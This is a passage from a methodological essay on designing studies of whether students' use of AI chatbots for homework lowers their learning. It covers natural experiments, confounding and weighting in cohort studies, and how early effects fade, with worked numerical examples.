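A fall of 1.4 SD would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. The World Bank calls this fall extraordinarily large by the standards of education research, more than four times the size of the 0.31 SD gain from the Nigerian after-school programme.

The size of the loss in SDs depends on the spread of marks used to calculate it. In mathematics alone, where marks are more spread out, the loss is 0.84 SD. But the 1.4 SD figure understates the loss, because the researchers divide by a spread that includes the lower marks of students already using AI. In September 2022, before the losses, later AI users' average marks had an SD of about 11 points. Against that spread, a loss of 20 points is about 1.8 SD.

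Strömberg and colleagues defend the size of their estimate partly by comparing it with the 17 percent loss in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues. The two figures are close, but a percentage of an average score depends on how hard the test is. A loss of ten marks is 20 percent of an average of 50 but 12.5 percent of an average of 80.

The cause also seems puzzlingly small. AI users spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, only 5 to 6 percent of their study time. The researchers argue that homework is a form of practice testing, one of the most effective ways to learn, and that students who outsource weekend assignments probably outsource other work too. Such students may also get less out of lessons that build on homework they skipped. These explanations are plausible, but the study has no data on them.

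Their most useful evidence on the mechanism comes from homework time. More than five months after starting, 81 percent of users finished assignments faster than the quickest non-users. They got high homework marks but very low exam marks. The remaining users took about as long as non-users and did about as well on exams. These slower users had average marks before they started, so they were not just the strongest students. Making the faster users spend longer might still not restore their marks, because something else, such as attentive parents, could explain both the time and the results.

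The study makes it likely that homework outsourcing lowered exam marks in this county, and the Turkish trial, which used random assignment, found an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 16 percent loss among recent starters is a better estimate than the 25 percent loss among the earliest, but shocks may have caused part of even the smaller loss.

The study also measures school achievement rather than general reasoning. It did not test whether students could solve unfamiliar problems, judge a doubtful claim, or persist alone. Marks fell most in social science (27 percent) and least in Chinese (9 percent). General reasoning or the amount of memorizing each subject requires might explain this pattern.

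### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems on the ALEKS mathematics platform, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on the screen. Because the study compared problems rather than students, it did not need to identify who uses AI. The data cover Grade 5 to college from 2015 to 2025.

The researchers calculated the average time students spent on each topic in each quarter, then tested whether the gap between word problems and graph problems changed after ChatGPT's release. Anything that affects both kinds, such as weaker students or a faster website, cancels out. Time on word problems fell by 27 percent among college students, nearly as much as among high-school students. Before ChatGPT, students had been taking very slightly longer on word problems relative to graph problems, so the earlier trend cannot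 explain the drop.

A second comparison is between students who take an ALEKS test under supervision and those who take it at home. Over 400 American colleges use the test to place new students in mathematics courses. Time on word problems fell by 12 percent relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones. If students had simply become faster at word problems, they would have been faster in both settings.

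The researchers measured learning with the test that students retake after practising on the platform. One question in 30 is chosen regardless of the student's level, which prevents the software's question selection from distorting the comparison. On these questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent over eleven quarters under supervision and rose by 85 percent without it.

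The 25 percent fall in odds in the supervised result would lower a starting score of 80 percent correct to 75 percent, because the odds would go from 4:1 to 3:1. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* mistakenly equates it with a fall from about 80 percent to about 60 percent. The estimate is also imprecise and rests on only 6,698 answers. Starting from 80 percent, the plausible range runs from about 69 percent correct to almost no change.

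Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could lower supervised test scores while raising unsupervised ones. Any other single cause is unlikely to do both, but two causes together could. AI might help students cheat on unsupervised tests without affecting what they learn, while a decline in reading, perhaps because of school closures during the pandemic, made word problems harder for everyone. The time students spent on supervised tests stayed steady, which is some evidence against this explanation, since weaker readers would probably take longer. AI may well be the better explanation, but the rise in unsupervised scores does not show that AI caused the fall in supervised scores.

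The learning result also comes from people entering college. For high-school students and younger children, the study shows only that they spend less time on word problems. The time data and the test data come from different students, so nobody can check whether the students who did their homework faster were the ones who did worse on the test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although a finding that students are skipping the learning does not obviously help sell online homework.

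A more serious limitation for studying lasting effects is that the design measures only the difference between word problems and graph problems. If years of outsourcing work to AI made students worse at reasoning in general, they would get worse at both, and the comparison would miss the loss that matters most. The design will also stop working as AI improves, because models that read images and operate a web browser can do graph problems too, leaving no unaffected kind of problem for comparison.

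### Release dates, bans and outages

The release of a new model is useful as a natural experiment because no child or parent controls the date. But a release reaches nearly everyone at once, so a study needs to compare against something that the release affected less. The ALEKS study used graph problems for this comparison. To measure long-run effects on children, a study would have to compare groups of people instead of types of problems.

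Differences in how well chatbots handle different languages could provide one natural experiment. If chatbots become good at one language several years before another, children in a country that teaches in both would gain access to a capable chatbot at different ages. Researchers would have to test both groups on the same skills and show that the groups had been developing in parallel before the first gained access. Many of the children with later access would probably also know the other language well enough to use it with a chatbot, which would reduce the difference in access between the groups.

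Bans and outages create the opposite contrast by taking AI away. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and outages last only hours. If outsourcing thinking to AI slowed the growth of a child's reasoning by 0.10 SD for each year of use, the loss would be serious by the end of school, but four weeks without AI would make a difference of only 0.008 SD. Detecting that would take about half a million children, even if none of them switched to another chatbot.

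Even a clear result would be hard to interpret as a lasting effect. A drop in marks in the first week of an AI ban may show only that students are out of practice at working without AI.

Short interruptions are better suited to measuring exposure. If a chatbot fails on a Sunday evening and homework takes twice as long as usual at one school but the usual time at another, students at the first school were probably outsourcing more of their work. Researchers could measure homework time from the homework platform's timestamps, without relying on students to report their own AI use. They would need data from several outages, because students can also wait for the service to return or use another chatbot.

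China's ban on ChatGPT lasted much longer, but it shows how a long ban loses its value for research. Chinese companies soon offered substitutes, and so many students adopted them that their AI use now differs little from that of students in a country without a ban.

### Age limits

An age limit seems to offer an almost perfect comparison. ChatGPT's terms, for example, set a minimum age of 13. Children just over 13 are very similar to children just under it, except that only the older group may open an account. Economists call a comparison across such a cut-off a regression discontinuity, and it often provides strong evidence about immediate effects.

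Comparing children just above and just below a minimum age for AI use can show very little about effects that take years, because the younger children soon reach the limit too. Suppose two girls born a month apart each start using a chatbot on their 13th birthday and keep using it. If they take a test together just after the younger one turns 17, one has used AI for 48 months and the other for 49, so the comparison measures the effect of only one extra month.

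Researchers can widen the comparison to children born within six months of the cut-off on either side, which gives an average difference of half a year. Age then confounds the comparison. ABCD participants' vocabulary grew by roughly 0.13 SD per six months between about 10 and 12. If AI use lowers scores by 0.05 SD in half a year, ordinary growth at that age is more than twice as large as the effect, and researchers have to subtract it accurately.

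Children also ignore age limits, and some use AI apps as early as 8 or 9. If a limit reduces the share of children using AI only from 40 to 30 percent, the average effect across all children is a tenth of the effect on the children whose use it changed.

The table shows how much difference various comparisons would make to a test score, if each year of use cost 0.10 SD.

| Comparison | Difference in use | Visible effect |
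| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-week ban that everyone obeys | 4 weeks | −0.008 SD |
| Age limit, children born a month apart | 1 month | −0.008 SD |
| Age limit, children born within six months of the cut-off | 6 months | −0.05 SD |
| Some schools start three years earlier, no use before | 3 years | −0.30 SD |
| Some schools start three years earlier, raising use from 80% to 95% | 3 years for 15% of children | −0.045 SD |

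A rule tied to date of birth would be far more informative than a minimum age. Some governments have proposed permanently banning tobacco sales to everyone born after a certain day. If a school system similarly banned chatbots from homework for every child who starts school after a given year, children born days apart could have different access for a decade. These children would also be in different school years, so researchers would need to compare them with the same two year groups in places without the rule.

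### Rollouts in schools and countries

School systems that introduce AI at different times could create differences of several years in students' exposure, as the uneven arrival of television did in American cities. The best case would be a few dozen districts that start in different years for an arbitrary reason, such as when an old software contract expires. Districts that start early because their leaders are ambitious will also differ in other ways, and their scores may already be rising.

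A comparison between a few well-known districts, such as Miami-Dade with its Gemini programme and New York City and Los Angeles with their restrictions, is much weaker. Anything else that changes in Miami in the same years, such as a new curriculum or a wave of new arrivals, will look like an effect of Gemini. The test data are also poorly suited to the comparison, because the National Assessment of Educational Progress reports scores for all three districts only in grades 4 and 8.

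As the last two rows of the table show, the main difficulty is that an official rollout may change very little where children already have free chatbots. Like a trial whose comparison group uses AI at home, a study of such a rollout can then show only what the school's tool adds.

When a policy takes effect across a whole country at once, as England's calculator ban did, researchers have no comparison group inside the country. Governments could avoid this at little cost by introducing AI region by region in random order, and by giving every region the same unassisted test, starting the year before the first region gets AI. They would have to do this soon, at least for children who have not yet started using AI. The Chinese study was possible because some students had never used AI, and they made up a fifth of students in June 2025. As that share shrinks, researchers will be able to compare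 children who started at different ages, but will lose the comparison with children who never started.

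## What can cohort studies show, and how does confounding mislead them?

In a cohort study, families decide how their children use AI, so researchers have to work out how much of any later difference in cognition comes from AI use and how much existed already.

### Weaker students may turn to AI

Lepp and Kaimre (2025), in *Does generative AI help in learning programming*, studied 231 first-year students in a programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. In the eighth week they asked how often the students used AI assistants, then compared the answers with marks on two programming tests, the final exam and the whole course. Petrova (2025) reports in *Frequent AI chatbot use associated with lower grades among computer science students* that more frequent users scored lower on all four.

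Using chatbots may have weakened the students' programming skills, or students who were already struggling may have turned to chatbots more often. The second possibility is called reverse causation because the outcome affects the supposed cause. Lepp and Kaimre lean towards this explanation, writing that the link arises "likely as weaker students rely more on study aids".

The survey gives mixed evidence on whether chatbot use slowed learning. The link was strongest for the first test. If chatbots were eroding skills week by week, it should probably have grown towards the final exam. But frequent users said they tried fewer ways of solving each problem and asked teaching assistants for help less often, and both habits could slow learning. The fifth of students who avoided AI mostly said they wanted to solve problems on their own, and students with that attitude might do well in any course.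 A single survey can't separate these explanations because it has no measure of how well the students could program before they started using AI.

### A gap that AI did not cause

Suppose that AI has no effect on reasoning, but that future heavy users are 0.4 SD weaker in reading at age 10, before any of them has used a chatbot. If children who read 1 SD better at 10 score 0.6 SD higher in reasoning at 14, the heavy users will score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 SD lower at 14, even though AI caused none of the difference. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from eight weeks of Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone.

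Testing reading at 10 and comparing children who got the same score removes only part of the confounding, because luck and tiredness affect test scores. If the test's reliability within each group is 0.7, then 30 percent of the variation in scores is noise, and a 1-point difference in the reading score predicts a difference of only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 points in later reasoning. Adjusting for the score therefore removes 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.17 SD of the gap and leaves about 0.07 SD.

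The gap remains because, among people with the same score, heavy users are on average weaker readers than light users. Heavy users come from a weaker group, so their scores are more likely to include some good luck. *Unmasking artifactual links* notes that regression analysis assumes error-free measures of every confounder, an assumption researchers often overlook.

A false loss of 0.07 SD matters because it is about as large as the real gain in the two-year Tennessee trial, which was 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. A larger sample makes the false loss more likely to be statistically significant. With 2,000 heavy users and 2,000 light users, that would happen about three times in four. Testing each child's reading twice before first use would raise the reliability to about 0.82 and cut the false loss to about 0.04 SD.

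The groups may also differ in ways other than reading, and each difference that the researchers measure badly or not at all adds another false gap.

### When marks and AI use affect each other

Confounding is harder to deal with when it changes over time. A child with poor marks may start using a chatbot, which affects her next marks, and those marks affect whether she keeps using it. Last term's marks are then a confounder, because they influence both later AI use and later ability, but they are also one of the ways earlier AI use affects later ability. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a "double bind". Screen-time researchers faced the same problem when they disagreed about whether to control for attitudes to school.

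An invented example with 1,000 children shows the problem. Half of them use AI for homework in grade 7, for reasons unrelated to ability. By the end of the year, 60 percent of the users have low marks, compared with 40 percent of the non-users. In grade 8, 75 percent of the children with low marks use AI, compared with 25 percent of the rest. All the children then take a test without AI. Low marks in grade 7 are associated with a score 10 points lower, and AI use in grade 8 lowers the score by another 4 points.

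The true effect of using AI in both grades is to lower the average score by 6 points. Grade 8 use lowers it by 4. Grade 7 use lowers it by 2, because it gives low marks to an extra 20 percent of children, and low marks reduce a child's score by 10 points. But the 275 children who used AI in both grades average 57.8, and the 275 who used it in neither average 68.2. This 10.4-point gap overstates the effect because low marks led many children who had used AI in grade 7 to use it again in grade 8.

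If the researchers instead compare only children who had similar marks after grade 7, the gap is 4 points. This gap is too small because it leaves out the damage that AI did by lowering those marks.

Inverse-probability weighting solves the problem by giving more weight to children whose choice to use or avoid AI was unusual for their marks. Researchers use each child's marks to estimate how likely she was to make the choice she made in grade 8, and weight her by 1 divided by that probability.

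| AI use | Marks after grade 7 | Children | Probability of their grade 8 choice | Weight | Weighted number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither grade | Low | 50 | 25% | 4 | 200 | 60 |
| Neither grade | Not low | 225 | 75% | 1.33 | 300 | 70 |
| Both grades | Low | 225 | 75% | 1.33 | 300 | 56 |
| Both grades | Not low | 50 | 25% | 4 | 200 | 66 |

Of the 200 children who avoided AI in grade 7 and still got low marks, 150 started using it in grade 8. The 50 who didn't start have a weight of 4, so they also stand in for those 150. The weighted averages are 66 for children who never used AI and 60 for those who used it in both grades, which gives the true difference of 6 points. The weighting works because it removes the link between marks and grade 8 AI use without holding the marks constant. (Grade 7 use needs no weights here because it was unrelated to ability.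 In a real study, researchers would weight for that choice too.)

The error from ordinary methods can be much larger. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people in which two rounds of a treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome from 66 to 48 percent. A simple comparison makes the treatment look harmful, with a risk of 51 percent for treated people and 39 percent for untreated people. After the usual adjustment, both groups have a risk of 59 percent, so the treatment appears to have no effect. Weighting recovers the true figures.

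The best-known real case is *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000), which followed 2,178 HIV-positive men, 1,296 of whom started taking zidovudine, an early HIV drug. The men's immune cell counts predicted who would start the drug, and the drug then changed the counts. The death rate among men on zidovudine was 3.6 times the rate among the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3. Weighting for their changing health reduced it to 0.7, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0, so the drug probably lowered the death rate.

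A student who starts using a chatbot when her marks collapse is like a man who started zidovudine when his immune system was failing. In both cases, a strong raw association between use and poor outcomes can have the opposite sign from the true effect, though this is not evidence that chatbots help such students.

Weighting depends on conditions that nobody can fully check. The researchers must have measured everything that affects both AI use and later ability, an assumption that Hernán and colleagues call untestable. If some children start using AI because their parents separate, and the study records only marks, the weights will not remove the effect of the separation. The model that estimates the probabilities must also be correct. When Shinozaki and Suzuki deliberately used a slightly incorrect model, their estimates moved away from the true values.

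Finally, a cohort study needs both AI users and non-users among every kind of child. If 98 percent of struggling students use chatbots, each one who doesn't gets a weight of 50, and a few unusual children determine the result. As AI use becomes nearly universal, researchers will probably have to compare kinds of use, such as asking for answers and asking for hints.

### Comparing children with their own usual level

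Psychologists more often use cross-lagged panel models to decide which of two things came first. The basic model predicts each child's later development and later screen time from her earlier measures of both. If early screen time predicts later development but early development does not predict later screen time, researchers often conclude that screen time affected development.

Hamaker and colleagues (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that the model can mislead when children differ in stable ways. The random-intercept version gives each child a stable personal level on each measure and relates only the departures from it. Suppose Ella usually watches three hours of television a day and Tom usually watches one. The random-intercept version ignores this two-hour difference, which might reflect their families, and estimates whether Ella's next development score falls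 below her own usual level after a period when she watches four hours a day.

Madigan and colleagues used this model in a 2019 study of 2,441 Canadian children, whose mothers reported their screen time and development at ages 2, 3 and 5. More screen time at 2 predicted lower development scores at 3, and more at 3 predicted lower scores at 5. *Slower Development of Young Children May Be Linked to Excess Screen Time*, in Psychiatric News, reports that low scores did not predict more screen time later. Mori, one of Madigan's co-authors, wrote in *Screen time and developmental delays in children* that the study answers the "chicken or egg?" question of which comes first.

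The statistician Kevin McConway was less convinced. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, he pointed out that one estimate of the reverse effect was larger than the estimates Madigan's team emphasized, and missed statistical significance only because it was imprecise. He also noted that the team had adjusted for factors such as sleep and the mother's education, but not in the part of the model that concerns changes from one age to the next.

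*Screen Time and Developmental Performance Among Children at 1-3 Years of Age*, a later Japanese cohort study, found small links in both directions between screen time and communication skills. An extra SD of screen time at age 1 predicted communication scores 0.06 SD lower at age 2, while communication scores 1 SD higher at age 1 predicted 0.03 SD less screen time at age 2. The link from screen time to later communication was stronger, but some reverse causation appears to exist, as McConway's reading of the Canadian study allowed.

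Andrew Przybylski, whose work on teenagers' well-being was discussed earlier, praised the model but objected to the conclusions. He calculated that changes in screen time accounted for 0.36 to 0.64 percent of the variation in development, which corresponds to coefficients of 0.06 to 0.08. He said unmeasured changes in a child's life had probably caused the small correlations. If a mother becomes ill, for instance, her child may watch more television and have less conversation during the same months.

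The random-intercept model does not protect against such changes. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain that comparing people with themselves removes the influence of stable traits but not of anything that varies over time. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* adds that the model can produce false effects when a slowly changing outside influence acts on both measures.

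Methodologists disagree about when to use the random-intercept version. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, recommends models that separate out stable traits. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that adjusting for well-measured confounders is often a reasonable alternative. Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, found in simulations that the basic model was biased when some confounders were unmeasured, but that the newer models were also biased when their own assumptions failed.

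The random-intercept model has a more basic drawback for studying lasting effects, because it sets aside each person's usual level. If a girl outsources her homework to AI steadily from 11 to 17 and her reasoning suffers throughout, her heavy use and lower scores both become part of that level. The model mainly detects short-term changes, such as a worse score after a term of unusually heavy use. Rohrer and Murayama note that within-person comparisons can miss effects that take longer to unfold than the study lasts. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that AI does not stunt reasoning.

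Research on AI in education has begun to use these models with very few waves of data. The basic model in *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning* showed that students who took a more active part in week 1 of a course were better at managing their own learning in week 6. The random-intercept model did not reproduce this result, but it used only three waves of data and had estimation problems.

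### Siblings and identical twins

Siblings share parents, a home and usually a school. If a girl who had AI do her homework reasons worse at 17 than her sister who didn't, family income and the parents' education are unlikely to explain the difference. Identical twins also share their genes, so they are an even closer match. *Comparing findings from the random‐intercept cross‐lagged panel model* compares the twin method with the random-intercept model in research on harmful parenting, and points out that results from twins may not apply to other children.

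Sibling comparisons assume that siblings differ in AI use for reasons unrelated to their abilities. But parents may pay for an AI tutor for the child who is struggling, or take the chatbot away from the one who copies from it. Siblings also influence one another. If an older brother shows his sister how to get essays from a chatbot, her results suffer too, and the comparison understates the harm. Siblings born three years apart will have used different generations of chatbots at the same age.

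Errors in measuring AI use bias sibling comparisons more than comparisons of unrelated children. Siblings tend to use AI in similar amounts, so error makes up more of the measured difference between them. Suppose a measure of AI use has a reliability of 0.7 and siblings' measured use correlates at 0.5. The reliability of the difference between siblings is 0.4. A true loss of 0.20 SD would appear as 0.14 SD in a comparison of unrelated children and as 0.08 SD between siblings. When a sibling comparison finds a smaller effect than a comparison of unrelated children, researchers should check whether measurement error explains the gap before attributing it to family background.

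### Looking for hidden confounding

A negative control is a comparison in which AI cannot have had any effect, so any gap must come from something else. One option is to test whether later AI use "predicts" earlier ability. If children who are heavy users at 14 already scored 0.15 SD lower in reasoning than lighter users at 10, before they had used a chatbot, AI can't have caused that gap. The sociologists Elwert and Pfeffer, cited by Rohrer and Murayama, developed a way to use future values of the supposed cause to detect and reduce this kind of bias.

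Researchers can also compare heavy and light users on an outcome that AI should not affect, such as whether a child's vaccinations are up to date. If heavy users are behind on vaccinations even after adjustment, their families probably differ in ways the study has missed, such as how much time the parents have. This check assumes that whatever confounds the vaccination comparison also confounds the reasoning comparison. Finding no difference in vaccinations is weak reassurance, because a child's motivation could affect her reasoning scores without affecting her vaccinations.

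Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, the false gap equals the groups' difference in the hidden trait multiplied by the trait's effect on the outcome. Suppose heavy users score 0.10 SD lower on later reasoning after every adjustment. If they were also 0.25 SD less persistent, and each SD of persistence raised later reasoning by 0.4 SD, persistence would explain the entire gap. Such a trait would be less than half as important as reading was in the earlier example, so the 0.10 SD gap is weak evidence that AI use lowers reasoning.

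If the adjusted gap were 0.50 SD, the hidden trait would have to be about twice as important as reading to explain it, and it would be hard to think of such a trait that the study had missed. The method can't show whether the trait exists. Its usefulness depends on researchers choosing plausible values and reporting those that would overturn their result.

### Imitating a trial

Many mistakes in cohort studies come from comparing groups that no trial would have compared. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, recommend first describing the ideal randomized trial and then imitating it as closely as possible with the cohort's data, an approach called target trial emulation. Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, likewise advise researchers to define the population, when people become eligible, the exposure patterns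 to compare, and the outcome before choosing a statistical model. They note that psychologists who use cross-lagged models often skip this step.

An emulated trial of AI use for homework might enrol 11-year-olds who have never used a chatbot for schoolwork. It would compare those who start that year and continue until 14 with those who don't start before 14. Follow-up would begin on the same date for both groups and end with an unassisted reasoning test at 17. In place of random assignment, researchers would use baseline measurements and weights to adjust for measured differences between the groups.

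Grouping children by whether they used AI at the start of the study prevents a common error. Suppose 100 children start using AI at 11. Twenty do badly, and by 13 their parents have stopped them from using it. Those 20 average 50 on the final test, while the other 80 average 70. Similar children who never used AI average 68. If a study counts only children who used AI for all three years as users, it compares 70 with 68, and AI appears to help. But all 100 children who started using AI average 66, so starting lowered scores by 2 points on average.

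Comparing all children who started using AI with all who didn't estimates the cohort equivalent of an intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of using AI for the full three years, researchers also need weights that account for why some children stopped.

Emulating a trial prevents errors in timing and selection, but it doesn't make the children's choices random. The emulated trial of 11-year-olds still assumes that starters and non-starters with the same measured characteristics would have developed alike if none of them had started.

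### Age, period and cohort

Studies of change over time also have to separate the effects of a child's age, the calendar year (called the period) and the birth year (called the cohort). They can't separate them completely, because any two of the three determine the third. For example, a child born in 2011 who takes a test in 2026 is about 15.

The invented scores below come from a test that 12- and 15-year-olds took in two years.

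| Age at test | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 50 (born 2011) | 47 (born 2014) |
| 15 | 65 (born 2008) | 62 (born 2011) |

One explanation is that children gain 5 points for each year of age, while something happening to everyone, perhaps AI, takes away 1 point per calendar year. Another is that children gain only 4 points a year, nothing has changed since 2023, and children born in each year score 1 point lower than those born the year before, perhaps because parents read less to their toddlers. Both explanations fit all four scores exactly. If the trends are steady, testing more children or testing in more years would not show which is right.

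Researchers can easily confuse the effects of ageing with those of the period. *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a post on the Replication Index research blog, discusses German survey data in which young, middle-aged and older adults' answers to personality questions shifted by nearly the same amount between 2005 and 2013. It attributes the change to the period rather than ageing. That may be right, but everyone in the survey also became eight years older, so the data would look the same if personality changed at a constant rate throughout adulthood.

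Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends, because ageing doesn't speed up for everyone in the same year. A sudden change in 2023 would point to something that happened around then, but it wouldn't identify the cause, since schools were still dealing with the aftermath of pandemic closures when chatbots arrived.

Changes in national test scores do not by themselves show how AI affects learning. Average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by a record 15 points between the 2018 and 2022 rounds of PISA, and students took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT was released. Some of the same causes may contribute to any further fall, and if scores rise, recovery from the pandemic could be hiding harm from AI.

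This problem affects even comparisons within one institution. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025 to compare grades before and after ChatGPT's release in courses that rely on take-home work, which AI can do, and courses that rely on in-class exams. The estimated effects were small and changed depending on whether the pandemic's effect on grades was assumed to have lasted or faded. A national average gives much weaker evidence because it doesn't compare types of course.

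A cohort study can do better than a national trend because it can compare children of the same age and birth year, in the same calendar year, who use AI differently. This comparison removes all three influences, but researchers again have to explain why the children made different choices.

### A cohort that could give a useful answer

A cohort study of this question should first test children before they start using AI. Some of the children in Maheux and colleagues' logs were using AI apps by age 8 or 9, so researchers should recruit children by age 7 and follow them until 18.

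| What the study collects | How | Why it is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability before first use | Two reading and two reasoning tests at age 7 | Reduces the false gap that noisy tests leave |
| Unassisted ability afterwards | Supervised tests every year, with the same core tasks | Shows growth, and whether a loss remains after AI use stops |
| AI use | Logs from a subsample, with requests sorted by what the AI did, and short surveys of everyone | Separates copying from being tutored and corrects the surveys |
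| Reasons for starting or stopping | A short question to child and parent each term | Reveals confounding events such as illness or a bad report |
| Schoolwork and school life | School records of marks, absences and changes of school, every term | Provides the changing confounders that weighting needs |
| Brothers and sisters | Recruit younger siblings when they turn 7 | Allows comparisons within families |
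| Negative controls | Vaccination records and scores from before first use | Tests for hidden differences between families |
| Several birth years | New groups of 7-year-olds in 2027, 2029 and 2031 | Helps to separate starting age from the version of the AI |

The order in which researchers measure things each year matters as much as what they measure. They should record marks and family events at the end of one term and AI use during the next, so that they know which came first. An annual questionnaire that asks about both for the past twelve months would leave the order unclear, which was the problem in the Tartu study.

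School records are especially valuable because they continue when a family stops answering questionnaires. If the children who drop out are mostly those whose marks are falling, the remaining sample will make AI look safer than it is. Hernán and colleagues used a second set of weights to account for men who left their study, and school marks would let education researchers do the same. Researchers would need to get the family's permission at the outset for continued access to the records.

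The plan researchers register before the first tests should describe the emulated trial and state how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change their conclusion. It should also name the kinds of use they will compare if almost every child uses AI by age 12.

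## How long must a study run, and how many children does it need?

A study can find a lasting effect only if it keeps testing children after they stop using AI. If former AI users score below the comparison group, that gap can later close, stay the same or widen. If it closes, AI only delayed the children. If it stays the same, they never made up the loss, and if it widens, the early loss is also slowing their later learning.

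The invented gaps below are between children who had chatbots do their homework from age 11 to 14 and then stopped, and similar children who never used chatbots.

| Time of the unassisted test | Gap closes | Gap stays | Gap widens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The day they stop | −0.30 SD | −0.30 SD | −0.30 SD |
| After eight weeks without AI | −0.20 SD | −0.20 SD | −0.20 SD |
| One year later | −0.10 SD | −0.20 SD | −0.25 SD |
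| Three years later | 0 | −0.20 SD | −0.35 SD |

An eight-week study would give the same result in all three cases. By three years the differences are large, but researchers need the tests in between to see whether the gap is still changing.

A gap measured in standard deviations can also shrink while the gap in points stays the same, because scores may spread out as children get older. A 5-point gap is 0.25 SD when the SD is 20 but 0.20 SD when it is 25. Researchers should therefore put all the tests on one scale by repeating some questions from year to year, and report the gap in points as well.

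### A period without AI, and a test of relearning

A test on the day AI is removed can't separate lost ability from being out of practice. Liu and colleagues removed an AI helper without warning and saw worse unassisted performance within minutes. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) found no detectable harm to performance just after AI was removed, and a modest benefit for participants with less education. The researchers call these results "carry over" instead of learning, because such an early test can't show whether a skill lasts.

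An AI-free period before the main test lets the temporary part of the drop wear off. Both groups should spend it doing the same ordinary schoolwork by themselves, because a summer holiday would leave them just as out of practice. Nobody knows how long this period should be. Eight weeks is a guess, and a much longer period would start to repair the loss that the study is trying to measure. Testing at the beginning and end of the period shows how much of the drop was temporary.

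A low score can mean either that children forgot a skill or that they never acquired it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students right after a programming task and again 48 hours later. Students who had used AI scored 41 percent on the first quiz and 39 percent on the second, while the others scored 53 and 52 percent. The gap hardly changed, so the AI users had learned less rather than forgotten faster. Forty-eight hours is too short to measure forgetting over a school year.

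For longer periods, researchers can test how quickly children relearn. In the 1880s, the memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much less time he needed to relearn a list than to learn it the first time. If learning takes 10 minutes and relearning takes 6, the savings are 40 percent. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) proves mathematically that this measure does not depend on how strongly the person first learned the material.

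The method needs adapting for AI users, because a child who copied her algebra from a chatbot has no meaningful first learning time. Researchers could instead teach her the old topic and an equally hard topic that is new to her, and compare how long each takes. Suppose the new topic takes children 10 lessons. If children who once did the old topic by themselves relearn it in 4 lessons and former AI users need 9, the AI users probably never learned much of it. If the AI users also need 4, they had learned the topic and were out of practice. This works for a specific skill such as solving equations, but it is much harder to apply to general reasoning, which children don't learn in a set number of lessons.

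### What usually happens to early effects

Educational research has a lot of evidence on what happens after a programme ends, nearly all of it about programmes meant to help. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) pooled 87 randomized trials. The average programme lasted about seven months, and the average child was nearly 8 when it started. Effects averaged 0.30 SD at the end of the programme, 0.21 SD 6 to 12 months later, and 0.07 SD after one to two years. Of the 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD, all but 37 had shrunk by the one-year follow-up.

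Their model predicts the effect after 6 to 12 months by multiplying the initial effect by 0.46 and adding 0.06. An effect of 0.30 SD becomes 0.20, but an effect of 0.10 SD hardly changes. They also tried to predict which programmes' effects would last from the children's age, the programme's length, whether it involved parents and several other features, but these explained little of the variation.

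The pattern also holds for skills other than schoolwork. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 86 trials with 56,662 participants and found that effects on cognitive and social-emotional skills faded at similar rates over the first 6 to 12 months. *Timing Matters*, a review of reading progress, cites a meta-analysis with a similar result, in which effects fell from 0.37 SD to 0.22 SD about 11 months after the programmes ended.

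One explanation for fadeout is that the comparison children catch up. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of an early mathematics curriculum faded faster at sites where children learned more in the following year. If losses from AI behave the same way, they will shrink fastest where schools teach the missing skill effectively once the AI use stops. Bailey and colleagues (2017) argued that gains last longest in skills that are teachable, fundamental, and unlikely to develop without the programme. The most lasting loss from AI might therefore be in a skill that children learn only by doing it themselves and that later teachers don't return to.

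These are reasons to expect that children would recover much of any loss, but nobody has shown that harms fade as benefits do. A programme's benefit fades while the children carry on at school as usual, whereas a child whose writing fell behind because of a chatbot will probably still have access to it.

Faded effects can also reappear. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, pooled 29 programmes with outcomes measured in childhood and after age 18. Effects on skills faded considerably within two years, yet the programmes had an average effect of about 0.04 SD on adult outcomes. In Boston, children who won a preschool place by lottery went further in education than those who did not, although their elementary school test scores were no different. An AI effect could disappear from test scores and still matter later, for example if a girl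 drops physics at 14 because of a bad year and never takes it up again.

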